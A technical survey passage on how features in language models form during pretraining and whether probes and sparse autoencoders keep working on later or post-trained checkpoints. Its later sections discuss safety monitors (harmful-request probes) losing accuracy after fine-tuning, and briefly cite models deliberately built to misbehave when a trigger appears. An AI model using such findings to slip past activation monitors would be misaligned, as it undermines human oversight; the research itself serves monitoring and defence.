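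A small experiment by Bryan Chan and colleagues fits this prediction. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live, with answers such as Kingston for Kaitlyn. Then they stated in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked again. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, but the fine-tuned model answered it four times, gave the memorized city twice, and gave a garbled name twice. When they used Toronto instead of Kjheergg, the fine-tuned model almost always followed the prompt, so even for these eight people the memorized answers only sometimes overrode the context.

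## Sparse features followed from the first steps to the last

Most of the findings so far concern parts of a model that are easy to identify at different checkpoints. L13H7 is the same head throughout a run, whatever its function. Features have no such fixed position, so a researcher who finds one direction that responds to plural nouns at step 1,000 and another at step 143,000 must first decide whether they are the same feature. The answer depends partly on the method used.

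### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. Researchers train it on a model's activity at one layer, without changing the model. Given the activity at one position in a text, *x*, the SAE computes a strength for every feature on a long list, then rebuilds *x* from the active ones:

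strength of feature *i*: *fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

rebuilt activity: *x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ* *dᵢ*

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The encoder weights *eᵢ* determine when the feature fires, and the feature then adds its decoder direction *dᵢ* to the rebuilt activity. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activity, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some SAEs drop the second part and keep only the *k* strongest features. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, *x* has 768 numbers, and an SAE might have 49,152 features with 32 active at a time.

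Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe one feature that fires on the word "century" and another, which they label "user authentication", that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()".

### Matching features between checkpoints

Features in an SAE are numbered arbitrarily, like heads in a layer, and two SAEs can also learn different features from the same model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained with different seeds. After a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features recurred across seeds when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were. With less training, the shares at 64 and 128 were generally lower. A third or more of the features might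 therefore have no counterpart in another SAE even if the model had not changed, so a missing match is weak evidence that the model lost a feature.

One solution is to match features by what they respond to. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE at each checkpoint and recorded how strongly every feature fired on the same 20,000 tokens. For feature *u* at one checkpoint and *v* at the next, they computed the correlation

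*r* = Σ (*uₛ* − *ū*)(*vₛ* − *v̄*) / √[Σ (*uₛ* − *ū*)² × Σ (*vₛ* − *v̄*)²]

where *s* runs over the tokens. They paired off the features to make the total correlation as high as possible and accepted a pair only if *r* was at least 0.5. Directions play no part in this, so the method can recognize a feature whose direction has changed. But it does nothing to reduce the noise between separately trained SAEs.

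Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, starts each SAE from the finished SAE for the previous checkpoint, so each feature keeps its place on the list and the later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the usual training. They justify this with a proof that one training step with a small enough learning rate changes the model's activity only slightly. But consecutive Pythia checkpoints are up to 1,000 steps apart, and an SAE that starts from an earlier one may keep an old feature longer than an SAE trained from scratch would. Xu and colleagues compared their SAEs with conventionally trained ones and concluded that the method was not creating the patterns they saw.

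The third solution is a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for all the checkpoints together. If *aₜ* is the model's activity at checkpoint *t*, then

shared strengths: *f* = σ(Σₜ *Eₜ* *aₜ* + *b*)

rebuilt activity at checkpoint *t*: *âₜ* = *Dₜ* *f* + *bₜ*

loss = Σₜ |*aₜ* − *âₜ*|² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(*fᵢ* × |*dᵢ,ₜ*|)

Here σ sets weak strengths to zero, and Ω is a proxy for the number of active features. Each feature has one strength shared by all checkpoints but a separate direction *dᵢ,ₜ* at each checkpoint. If the model does not yet represent plural nouns at step 64, a direction for that feature at that step would not help to rebuild the activity, so the penalty shrinks its length almost to zero. The length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

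In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this by training a probe for each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the feature's direction was longer, and the correlation between length and error averaged −0.87.

A crosscoder can show a feature's direction turning, but because the strengths are shared, it has trouble with a feature that gradually shifts from responding to one kind of text to responding to another. It would tend to represent this as one feature fading while another grows.

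### Word statistics first, then features

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using the middle layer of each. They found two main groups of features. Features in the first group were already present in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Those in the second group began to form around step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training, and reached full strength at various later points. Some of these appeared quickly and others gradually.

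The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, so the models must be learning something else in that period. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with two tables, one of how common each token is and one of how often one token follows another. The predictions quickly came to match both tables, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach with these tables alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that pretraining has a statistical phase followed by a phase of learning features.

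They also measured how much room the features take up, by giving each one a share of a dimension:

share of feature *i* = |*dᵢ*|² / Σⱼ (*d̂ᵢ* · *dⱼ*)²

where *d̂ᵢ* is *dᵢ* scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two equally long features pointing the same way score ½ each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model squeezes the original features together to make room for new ones.

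Ge and colleagues report that most new features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints studied. Because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that first appears at that step can be present at no more than 66% of the 32, so these features must have lasted through nearly all the rest of training.

The new features' directions before step 1,000 were almost unrelated to their directions just after it. The directions then turned more slowly, and the final ones still clearly resembled those from just after step 1,000. The earlier directions may be mostly noise, which would help explain the sharp turn, since these features barely existed then. The later resemblance is more useful because it suggests that a direction found soon after step 1,000 still has some value at the end of training.

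More complex features tended to come later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity. The order was clearer for a few known types in the larger model. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form at around step 1,000 in Pythia, so when a head forms is a poor guide to when the related features appear.

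For subject-verb agreement, features for plural nouns appeared first. Later features detected phrases like "near the desk" and where they end, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Using a few dozen features, Ge and colleagues could disrupt or restore agreement at every checkpoint they tested. On the indirect object task, removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

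### The output layer changes at the same time

Some of the apparent change at step 1,000 may happen in the readout, the matrix that turns the last layer's activity into a score for each token. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights in three Pythia models and found that the readout reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the last layer's activity whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose the matching verb no more often than chance. Studies that date a skill by the model's answers can therefore miss information already present in its last layer.

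In four models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues changed only the readout's learning rate or the length of the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises. Raising the readout's learning rate made its features peak earlier, while shortening the warmup made no difference. At 0.27 billion tokens, the run with the highest readout learning rate had a loss 1.20 nats below the standard run's. By the end, at 10 billion tokens, all the runs were within 0.06 nats of one another. Each setting had only one run, but the example shows how a large early difference can come from something that hardly matters later.

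He and colleagues also found that how features typically rise and fade during training depends on the researcher's choices. In their main crosscoder for Pythia 1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. It also varied with the number of features and how sparse they were. The percentage of features that fade early therefore partly reflects how the crosscoder was set up.

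### Features that grow more abstract after accuracy levels off

A feature can be strongly present without affecting a given task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) measured each feature's effect on subject-verb agreement at different checkpoints. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Most crosscoders covered three checkpoints, chosen where accuracy or the model's activity changed markedly.

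For each feature they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much removing it favors the wrong verb:

*m* = log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb)

IE = *m* without the feature − *m* with it

A positive IE means that the feature helps. To see when a feature matters most, they divided the size of its effect at one checkpoint by the sum over all three:

RelIE at checkpoint *c* = |IE at *c*| / (|IE at 1| + |IE at 2| + |IE at 3|)

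Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then held steady. The features behind it kept changing. These are some of the RelIE values:

| What the feature fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
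| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Influence shifted from detectors for single words and word pieces to detectors for grammatical classes. OLMo showed the same trend up to 3 trillion tokens, though its accuracy had mostly leveled off after 33 billion. In Pythia, many of the important features were the same at 4 and 286 billion tokens, so later training replaced only some of them. Comparing only two checkpoints can be misleading. The feature for "man" would look stable from the first and last alone, although it had almost no effect in between.

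In BLOOM, features that work across several languages often replaced features for one language. At 6 billion tokens of training, one feature detected the main verb in English only. Later, the model had a feature for adjectives followed by prepositions in several languages. The number of important features shared by English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose considerably between 55 and 341 billion, with little change in accuracy over that later period. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared were for punctuation or parentheses.

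RelIE doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, and it gives a feature with tiny effects the same total weight as one with large effects. Bayazit and colleagues reduced the weighting problem by looking at the features with the largest effects. They acknowledge that people's labels are partly subjective, and the evidence that features become more abstract comes mostly from those labels. Still, the result fits the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B, where the number of neurons fell and a different head took over after the model had learned the skill.

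### Fifty lasting features

Stecher and colleagues make the strongest claim for early stability. They studied Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, using SAEs on four layers of each model. They call a feature a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 carriers in the smaller model (73%) and 29 of the 49 in the larger one (59%) were already present. The smaller model's loss at that step was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

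At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already closely resembled the final ones, but their directions were nearly unrelated to the final ones. To test whether this matters, Stecher and colleagues replaced the carriers' decoder directions in the final model's SAEs with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger. A rise of 0.96 nats means that the probability of the right token falls, on a geometric average, to about 38% of what it was. Removing the carriers entirely raised the loss by 0.90 and 0.52 nats, so the old directions were at least as damaging as having no carriers.

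Replacing the encoder weights instead cost 0.58 and 0.44 nats. This is easy to overlook in a result about stable firing patterns. The feature may respond to the same text at both checkpoints, but the weights that detect it early in training do not detect it properly later. (Whether a whole SAE can be reused on another checkpoint is a question for the next section.)

Using a different method, SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues also found that most feature directions in the 410-million-parameter Pythia moved a long way during training, and often kept moving after the feature's meaning had settled. This agreement matters because the result of Stecher and colleagues is partly built into their method. They accept a match only if the firing patterns are similar, so every carrier's firing must be fairly stable, but its direction need not be.

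All the feature directions could have turned together, which would make each one look different without changing the relations between them. So these results don't show that the model rearranges its features relative to one another. He and colleagues ran into a similar problem with readouts, where the result depended on which coordinates they used. Applying Pythia 1B's final readout to its activity at step 1,000 raised accuracy on agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but when they first rotated that readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy was only 56.6%.

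### How far the carriers can be trusted

The SAEs had very little training. They were trained for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each, which is at most about 256,000 tokens, compared with 800 million for the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues. In the smaller model, 256,000 tokens is about five for each of the 49,152 features. Stecher and colleagues report similar results from SAEs with more training, but the tenfold increase they tried in one layer would still be far below what the other studies used.

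Rare features are missing as well. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the tokens. With 32 of 49,152 features active on each token, an average feature fires on 0.065% of them. A feature must therefore be almost eight times as common as average to count, which excludes most features for particular people, places or topics. At the end of training, only 2,408 of the nearly 200,000 features in the smaller model's four SAEs met the cutoff, so the finding is about a small group of very common features.

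Requiring carriers to last also makes them seem to appear early, because a feature present at four of the six checkpoints must have appeared by step 40,000. Stecher and colleagues point out that the share present by step 1,000 rises from 73% to 86% when they require five checkpoints, and to 100% when they require all six. But the same 37 features are present by step 1,000 each time, and the share rises only because the total falls from 51 to 43 to 37. The 100% is guaranteed, since a feature present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first.

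To test whether the carriers matter, the researchers removed them from all four layers at once and compared the damage with that from two other groups of about the same size. Carriers tend to be broad, meaning that many narrower features fire on parts of the same text. The first comparison group was similarly broad but did not last as long. The second fired about as often as the carriers but had no narrower features under it. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals:

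| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad features that did not last | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Equally common features with none under them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for the first two rows overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that lasting features matter more than similar ones that came and went. The evidence from the larger model is much better. The researchers also say the carriers in the smaller model have 91 times the effect of the last group, but that ratio comes from dividing by a number close to zero. In the larger model, the ratio is about two.

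The most important carriers offer little evidence of early concepts. The researchers divided the 51 carriers in the smaller model by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with clear labels, such as words that open a sentence, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, though with a very wide interval (0.06 to 2.55). Many of those 19 fire on broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text.

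The researchers also couldn't reliably pick out the carriers in advance. They trained a classifier on features at step 1,000, and it ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time. But only four of the 37 features it ranked highest were carriers, which is still nine times better than chance.

The last layer of the smaller model is an exception to early stability. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features there fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept falling steadily. The layer's activity had collapsed into far fewer dimensions, and replacing it with the SAE's copy did more damage than replacing it with its average. An SAE with ten times as much training still had just 38 active features, and its copy did about as much damage as the average.

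### Which parts are enough to produce the behavior

SAEs and crosscoders learn to copy a model's activity, and an accurate copy can include a great deal that the model doesn't use. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured the difference at eight checkpoints of seven language models, including three Pythia models and OLMo 1B. They broke the activity at a layer into components with older mathematical methods, not SAEs. Then they learned a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each component, by minimizing

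damage to the target + λ × total size of the mask

The target could be the activity or the model's predictions. Finally, they put the masked activity back into the model and tested it on new text.

The typical mask kept 73% of the components when the target was the activity, but 6.6% when the target was the model's predictions. Keeping only that smaller set lowered accuracy by just 0.8 percentage points. But it copied the activity only slightly better than using the average activity everywhere, with 96% as much error.

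Bernas and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the final model's activity from the components at earlier checkpoints, using a learned translation between the two. This typically kept about 29% of the components and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The translation makes the test easier to pass because it can correct for changes in direction. These figures are medians over all the checkpoints and layers, so we can't tell from them when any particular concept became sufficient.

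The length of a crosscoder direction is therefore evidence that a feature is present, but not that the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it requires interventions, such as the ablations by Stecher and colleagues, or at least estimates of what interventions would do, like those behind RelIE.

### Untrained models get similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much SAE results depend on what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they also made versions with random weights, including the original weights at step 0 and random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones.

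They scored the features with a standard automatic test. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes an explanation. It is then given new passages with certain tokens marked, and judges from the explanation alone whether the feature fired on those tokens. In the largest Pythia, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, and several measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activity were also similar. The gap in explanation scores was wider in the smallest models.

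This is possible because a random network still processes a word in much the same way each time it occurs. The word "century" always enters as the same list of numbers, and random layers preserve some of that pattern, so an SAE can easily find a "century" feature. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

The features did differ in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

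*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*

where *pₜ* is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that fires on one word has an *H* of 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has an *H* of log 8. In trained models, *H* rose from the early layers to the late ones. In random models it stayed low. The researchers do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models, only that a good average score is not enough to show it.

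The main result of Ge and colleagues passes this check. Their crosscoders include step 0, the untrained model, and the features that begin around step 1,000 are nearly absent there. However, most features in the first two layers of the smaller Pythia were already present at step 0.

Xu and colleagues can separate the two kinds in a similar way. They took the 25 places where each finished feature fires most strongly and measured how alike the model's activity was at those places, compared with random places, at every checkpoint. Features for single tokens scored high before any training, so their "early emergence" is not learning. Features for broader concepts started lower and rose gradually, which does suggest that the model learned them. (Starting from finished features also means that this measure cannot reveal early features that the model later lost.)

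Random weights do not produce the kind of shift toward more abstract features that Bayazit and colleagues found. Their evidence also rests on estimated effects on agreement, a skill that an untrained model lacks. Computing *H* for the important features at each checkpoint would test the shift without relying on people's labels.

The evidence about the early carriers weakens the most. Their readable labels are not evidence of learning, even though a second language model agreed with 18 of the 20 it checked, because features of random models can also get good explanations. The damage from removing the carriers still shows that the final model depends on them, but many were already weakly active at step 0. Stecher and colleagues report slightly different shares for the smaller model, between 35% and 40%, or about 18 to 20 of the 51 features. These are among the 37 features (73%) that count as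 present by step 1,000, so only 17 to 19, about a third of the 51, were absent before training and present by that step.

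## Probes and feature dictionaries reused on later checkpoints

Recognizing the same feature at two checkpoints is also a practical problem for people who monitor models. They have a probe or an SAE that works on one checkpoint, and they want to keep using it after the developer trains the model further. Refitting a probe requires collecting labeled examples and recording the new model's activations on them. Training a new SAE can take hundreds of millions of tokens of text.

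Researchers fit a frozen tool, such as a probe or feature dictionary, to one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to another. Refitting the same kind of tool on the new checkpoint shows how well the frozen one could have done.

### What has to stay the same

A linear probe reads the activity *x* at one layer and position and computes

score = *w* · (*x* − *m*) / *s* + *b*

Here *m* and *s* are the average and the spread of each number in *x* over the training examples, and *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters. If the score is above a threshold, usually zero, the probe classifies the property as present.

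A frozen probe works on a later checkpoint only if layer 12 and "the last token" still refer to the same places, the examples still differ along *w*, and typical activity still matches *m* and *s*. Sharing a base model also seems to matter. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models built to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger in one such model also worked in others trained from the same base model, but not in those trained from a different one.

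Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if further training raised every score by the same large amount. But a probe with a fixed threshold would start flagging examples that lack the property.

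It takes a large rotation to spoil a good probe. Tsatsos calculates what happens if the two classes form equally round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ:

separation that the frozen probe keeps = cos θ × *d*′

AUROC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

*d*′ is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 has a *d*′ of 1.81. A 30° rotation reduces *d*′ to 1.57, which still gives an AUROC of 0.87. An 80° rotation reduces it to 0.31, which gives an AUROC of 0.59, little better than guessing.

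Reusing an SAE is riskier than reusing a probe, because thousands of encoder and decoder directions must all keep working. In Pythia, the inputs that activate a feature stabilize early in training, but the feature's direction stabilizes much later, so an SAE trained on a checkpoint from the first steps is a poor candidate for reuse.

A tool can fail even when the model's behavior hasn't changed. He et al. note that doubling one number in the last layer's output and halving the readout weights that multiply it leaves every prediction the same. A frozen probe on that layer would receive a different input.

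### Forecasting right answers during pretraining

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test within pretraining. Its probes use a model's activity on a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They are meant to replace benchmark runs during training, and on OLMo 3 7B they cut the time per checkpoint from 47 minutes to 3.

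To get training labels, the researchers had the model answer each question eight times and recorded the share of correct answers. The questions came from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The best probe was a small transformer that takes the activity of every layer as input. Another design turned a copy of the model into a forecaster using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable corrections to the model's weights.

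The table gives the average AUROC over the six benchmarks:

| Probe | Trained at step | On the same checkpoint | On the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Small transformer | 800,000 | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Small transformer | 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| LoRA | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| LoRA | 800,000 | 0.676 | 0.627 |
| LoRA | 1,400,000 | 0.674 | 0.632 |

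The small transformer trained at step 200,000 did almost as well on the last checkpoint as one trained 1.2 million steps later. The LoRA probe trained at step 200,000 lost about 60% of its margin over guessing. Liu and colleagues explain that a LoRA correction is fitted to particular weights, which keep changing during training. Results for the small transformers were similar in OLMo 3 32B, where one trained at step 100,000 scored 0.747 at step 656,000 and one trained at step 600,000 scored 0.757.

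Step 200,000 is early for OLMo 3, but the model had already trained on roughly 800 billion tokens by then, more than twice as many as in a full Pythia run. These results therefore provide little evidence about tools fitted while features are still forming.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between a model's activity and its success is a fixed property of the architecture. Another possible explanation is that some questions are hard at every checkpoint. A probe that learned to recognize hard questions from their wording would work on any later checkpoint without detecting anything about the model's own state. The two baselines, a linear probe and the model's loss on the question, do not rule this out.

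Another of their experiments suggests that the probe's forecasts depend largely on question difficulty. When they added random noise to OLMo 3's weights, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's forecast of that score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.76.

Something similar happened without any damage in Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland. The AUROC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 on its own checkpoint to 0.743 on the last one, at step 2,627,000, and its mean squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from the old probe's age and the rest from the last checkpoint being harder to forecast. The old probe could still be used to predict which questions the model will fail, but it would be a worse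 guide to how good the model has become.

### Dictionaries and readouts from other checkpoints

He et al. fitted an SAE to the readout of the final 160-million-parameter Pythia checkpoint, and it failed on early checkpoints. This is only indirect evidence about whether ordinary SAEs can be reused on later checkpoints, because this SAE describes the readout's weights instead of the model's activity, and it was tested on earlier checkpoints. But the result is consistent with feature directions settling late in training. Their crosscoders, which have a separate set of directions for each checkpoint, explained 81% to 92% of the variation in the readouts of four models.

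The readout reads the last layer's activity much as a probe does, so moving it between checkpoints can also test reuse. He and colleagues replaced the readout in early checkpoints of Pythia 1B with the one from step 1,000. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, this lowered the loss by 1.50 nats at step 256 and 0.15 nats at step 512, compared with each checkpoint's own readout. After the readout had reorganized, the activity at each checkpoint worked best with its own readout or one from a neighboring checkpoint.

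A tool refitted at every checkpoint can still be more useful at some stages of training than at others. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list of entities with a task assigned to each, followed by distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. They trained a new probe at each checkpoint to read the correct task from the model's activations. When the model's answer differed from the probe's, they pushed the activations toward the probe's answer.

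In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this steering lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training. A researcher who tried it only at step 8,000 would have had reason to abandon a method that works well on the final model. At step 8,000, steering toward the true answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, while steering toward the target given by the probe corrected 56. Difficulty in steering the model therefore does not fully explain the early failure.

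### Probes after post-training

Early studies gave reasons to expect interpretability tools to keep working after post-training. Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced how a base model tracks which entity has which attribute. In Tsatsos's summary, they found that the same components do this in the fine-tuned version, but more strongly. Jain and colleagues (2024) found that, in models trained on simple synthetic tasks, fine-tuning makes a small change on top of existing capabilities. The exceptions concern safety training in particular. Tsatsos cites Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), who found that some post-training methods produce a distinct mechanism for refusing requests.

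Tsatsos tested whether a frozen probe for harmful requests still works after the model is trained further. The probes were trained on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Tsatsos trained and tested the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

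The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and applying them to a successor without retraining changed their AUROC by −0.011 to +0.027. On new prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes were −0.015 to +0.053. AUROC changed this little even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. In the reasoning models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the angle. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weight vector *w*, where it can't affect the score.

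Tsatsos also measured directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the reasoning models, these rotated about as much as the safety directions did. Rotation is therefore normal in this kind of training, and a measured angle of 30° is not evidence that training affected a particular concept.

The probes' threshold transferred to the reasoning models less well than their ranking of prompts. On the base models, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. On the reasoning models, they wrongly flagged 38 to 68%, though their AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by at most 0.042.

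*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports that frozen probes did much worse in some tests. Duan fitted four kinds of probe to two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then changed the models in twelve ways. Some changes were quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and others were fine-tuning with LoRA. Duan counted an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

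Quantization caused a big drop in only 1 to 3% of cases, depending on the method, while fine-tuning caused one in 43 to 54%. It made no difference whether the LoRA corrections stayed separate or Duan merged them into the weights. The results also depended heavily on what the probe detects (all updates together):

| Probe | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Share with a big drop |
|---|---|---|---|
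| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situation (artificial prompts) | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Request a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

The two studies look contradictory, but the last row of the table uses XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, and there Duan also found little loss. Tsatsos may simply have picked a property that survives well. The amount of training is a poor guide too, since fine-tuning on 800,000 reasoning examples did less harm to Tsatsos's probes than small LoRA corrections did to Duan's probe for personal information. (Two of Duan's seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information, which may have changed exactly what that probe reads.)

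### The position in the prompt

The studies also probed different token positions. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Duan used the final token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins its answer.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared such positions directly in models from six families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. At every layer, Laubrock trained probes for authorship on the base model and tested them on the final post-trained model, and vice versa.

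Changing checkpoints lowered the probes' *d*′ by at most 0.15, averaged over the models, on the tokens of the text itself. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, it lowered *d*′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A fall in *d*′ from 2 to 1 corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76.

The chat messages provide most of the evidence for the good result on text positions. On the textbook summaries, 89% of the probe scores were already at the test's maximum, so a moderate loss would not have shown. On the chat messages, where a loss could show, the largest in any model was 0.16. Laubrock also recalculated *m* and *s* for each checkpoint, so the test covers changes in direction but not shifts in typical activity. Tsatsos kept the base model's values, which is closer to how someone would reuse a probe in practice.

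To see what post-training had changed, Laubrock swapped activity between base models and their fine-tuned versions in two families, OLMo 2 and Apertus. At layer 16 of 32, swapping the activity at the text tokens did almost nothing to the models' own judgments. Swapping it at the question and answer cue that follow the text carried over much or all of the difference between the two versions. The models had kept their representation of the text and changed how later positions use it. (In the lower layers of Apertus, the text tokens did contribute.)

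Other results are consistent with this. Laubrock cites Minder and colleagues (2026), who found that much of what chat fine-tuning adds is concentrated at the turn-marking tokens between the user's text and the answer. In a small check by Duan, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. A probe for a property of the user's text is therefore safer to reuse than a probe for what the model is about to do, although safety teams often want the second kind.

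Refitting a probe sometimes recovers only part of the lost performance. In four of Laubrock's six families, even new probes at the answer position did worse after post-training on at least one set of texts. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found partial recovery in OLMo 3 7B during reinforcement learning on code. On their task of matching entities and tasks, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Refitted probes reached 79.2%, recovering about half of the loss. The exact share is uncertain, because another probe measurement in the same paper showed no trend and the public release lacks some of the code.

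This result is also a reason not to assume that probes keep working after reinforcement learning. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed from their base models. Their activations on each prompt pointed in almost the same direction as the base model's (a cosine of at least 0.9998).

A frozen probe can also miss improvements even if its accuracy doesn't drop. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy on the entity task rose from 79% to 95% during supervised fine-tuning, so a probe that stayed at its base-model accuracy would have ended 16 points behind.

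### Feature dictionaries after post-training

SAEs fitted to base models usually work on the chat versions, as measured by how much the model's text-prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activity at one layer. Tsatsos cites results from Kissane and colleagues (2024) for Mistral 7B, in which an SAE from the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance on this measure and one from the chat model preserved 99.01%. For Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly.

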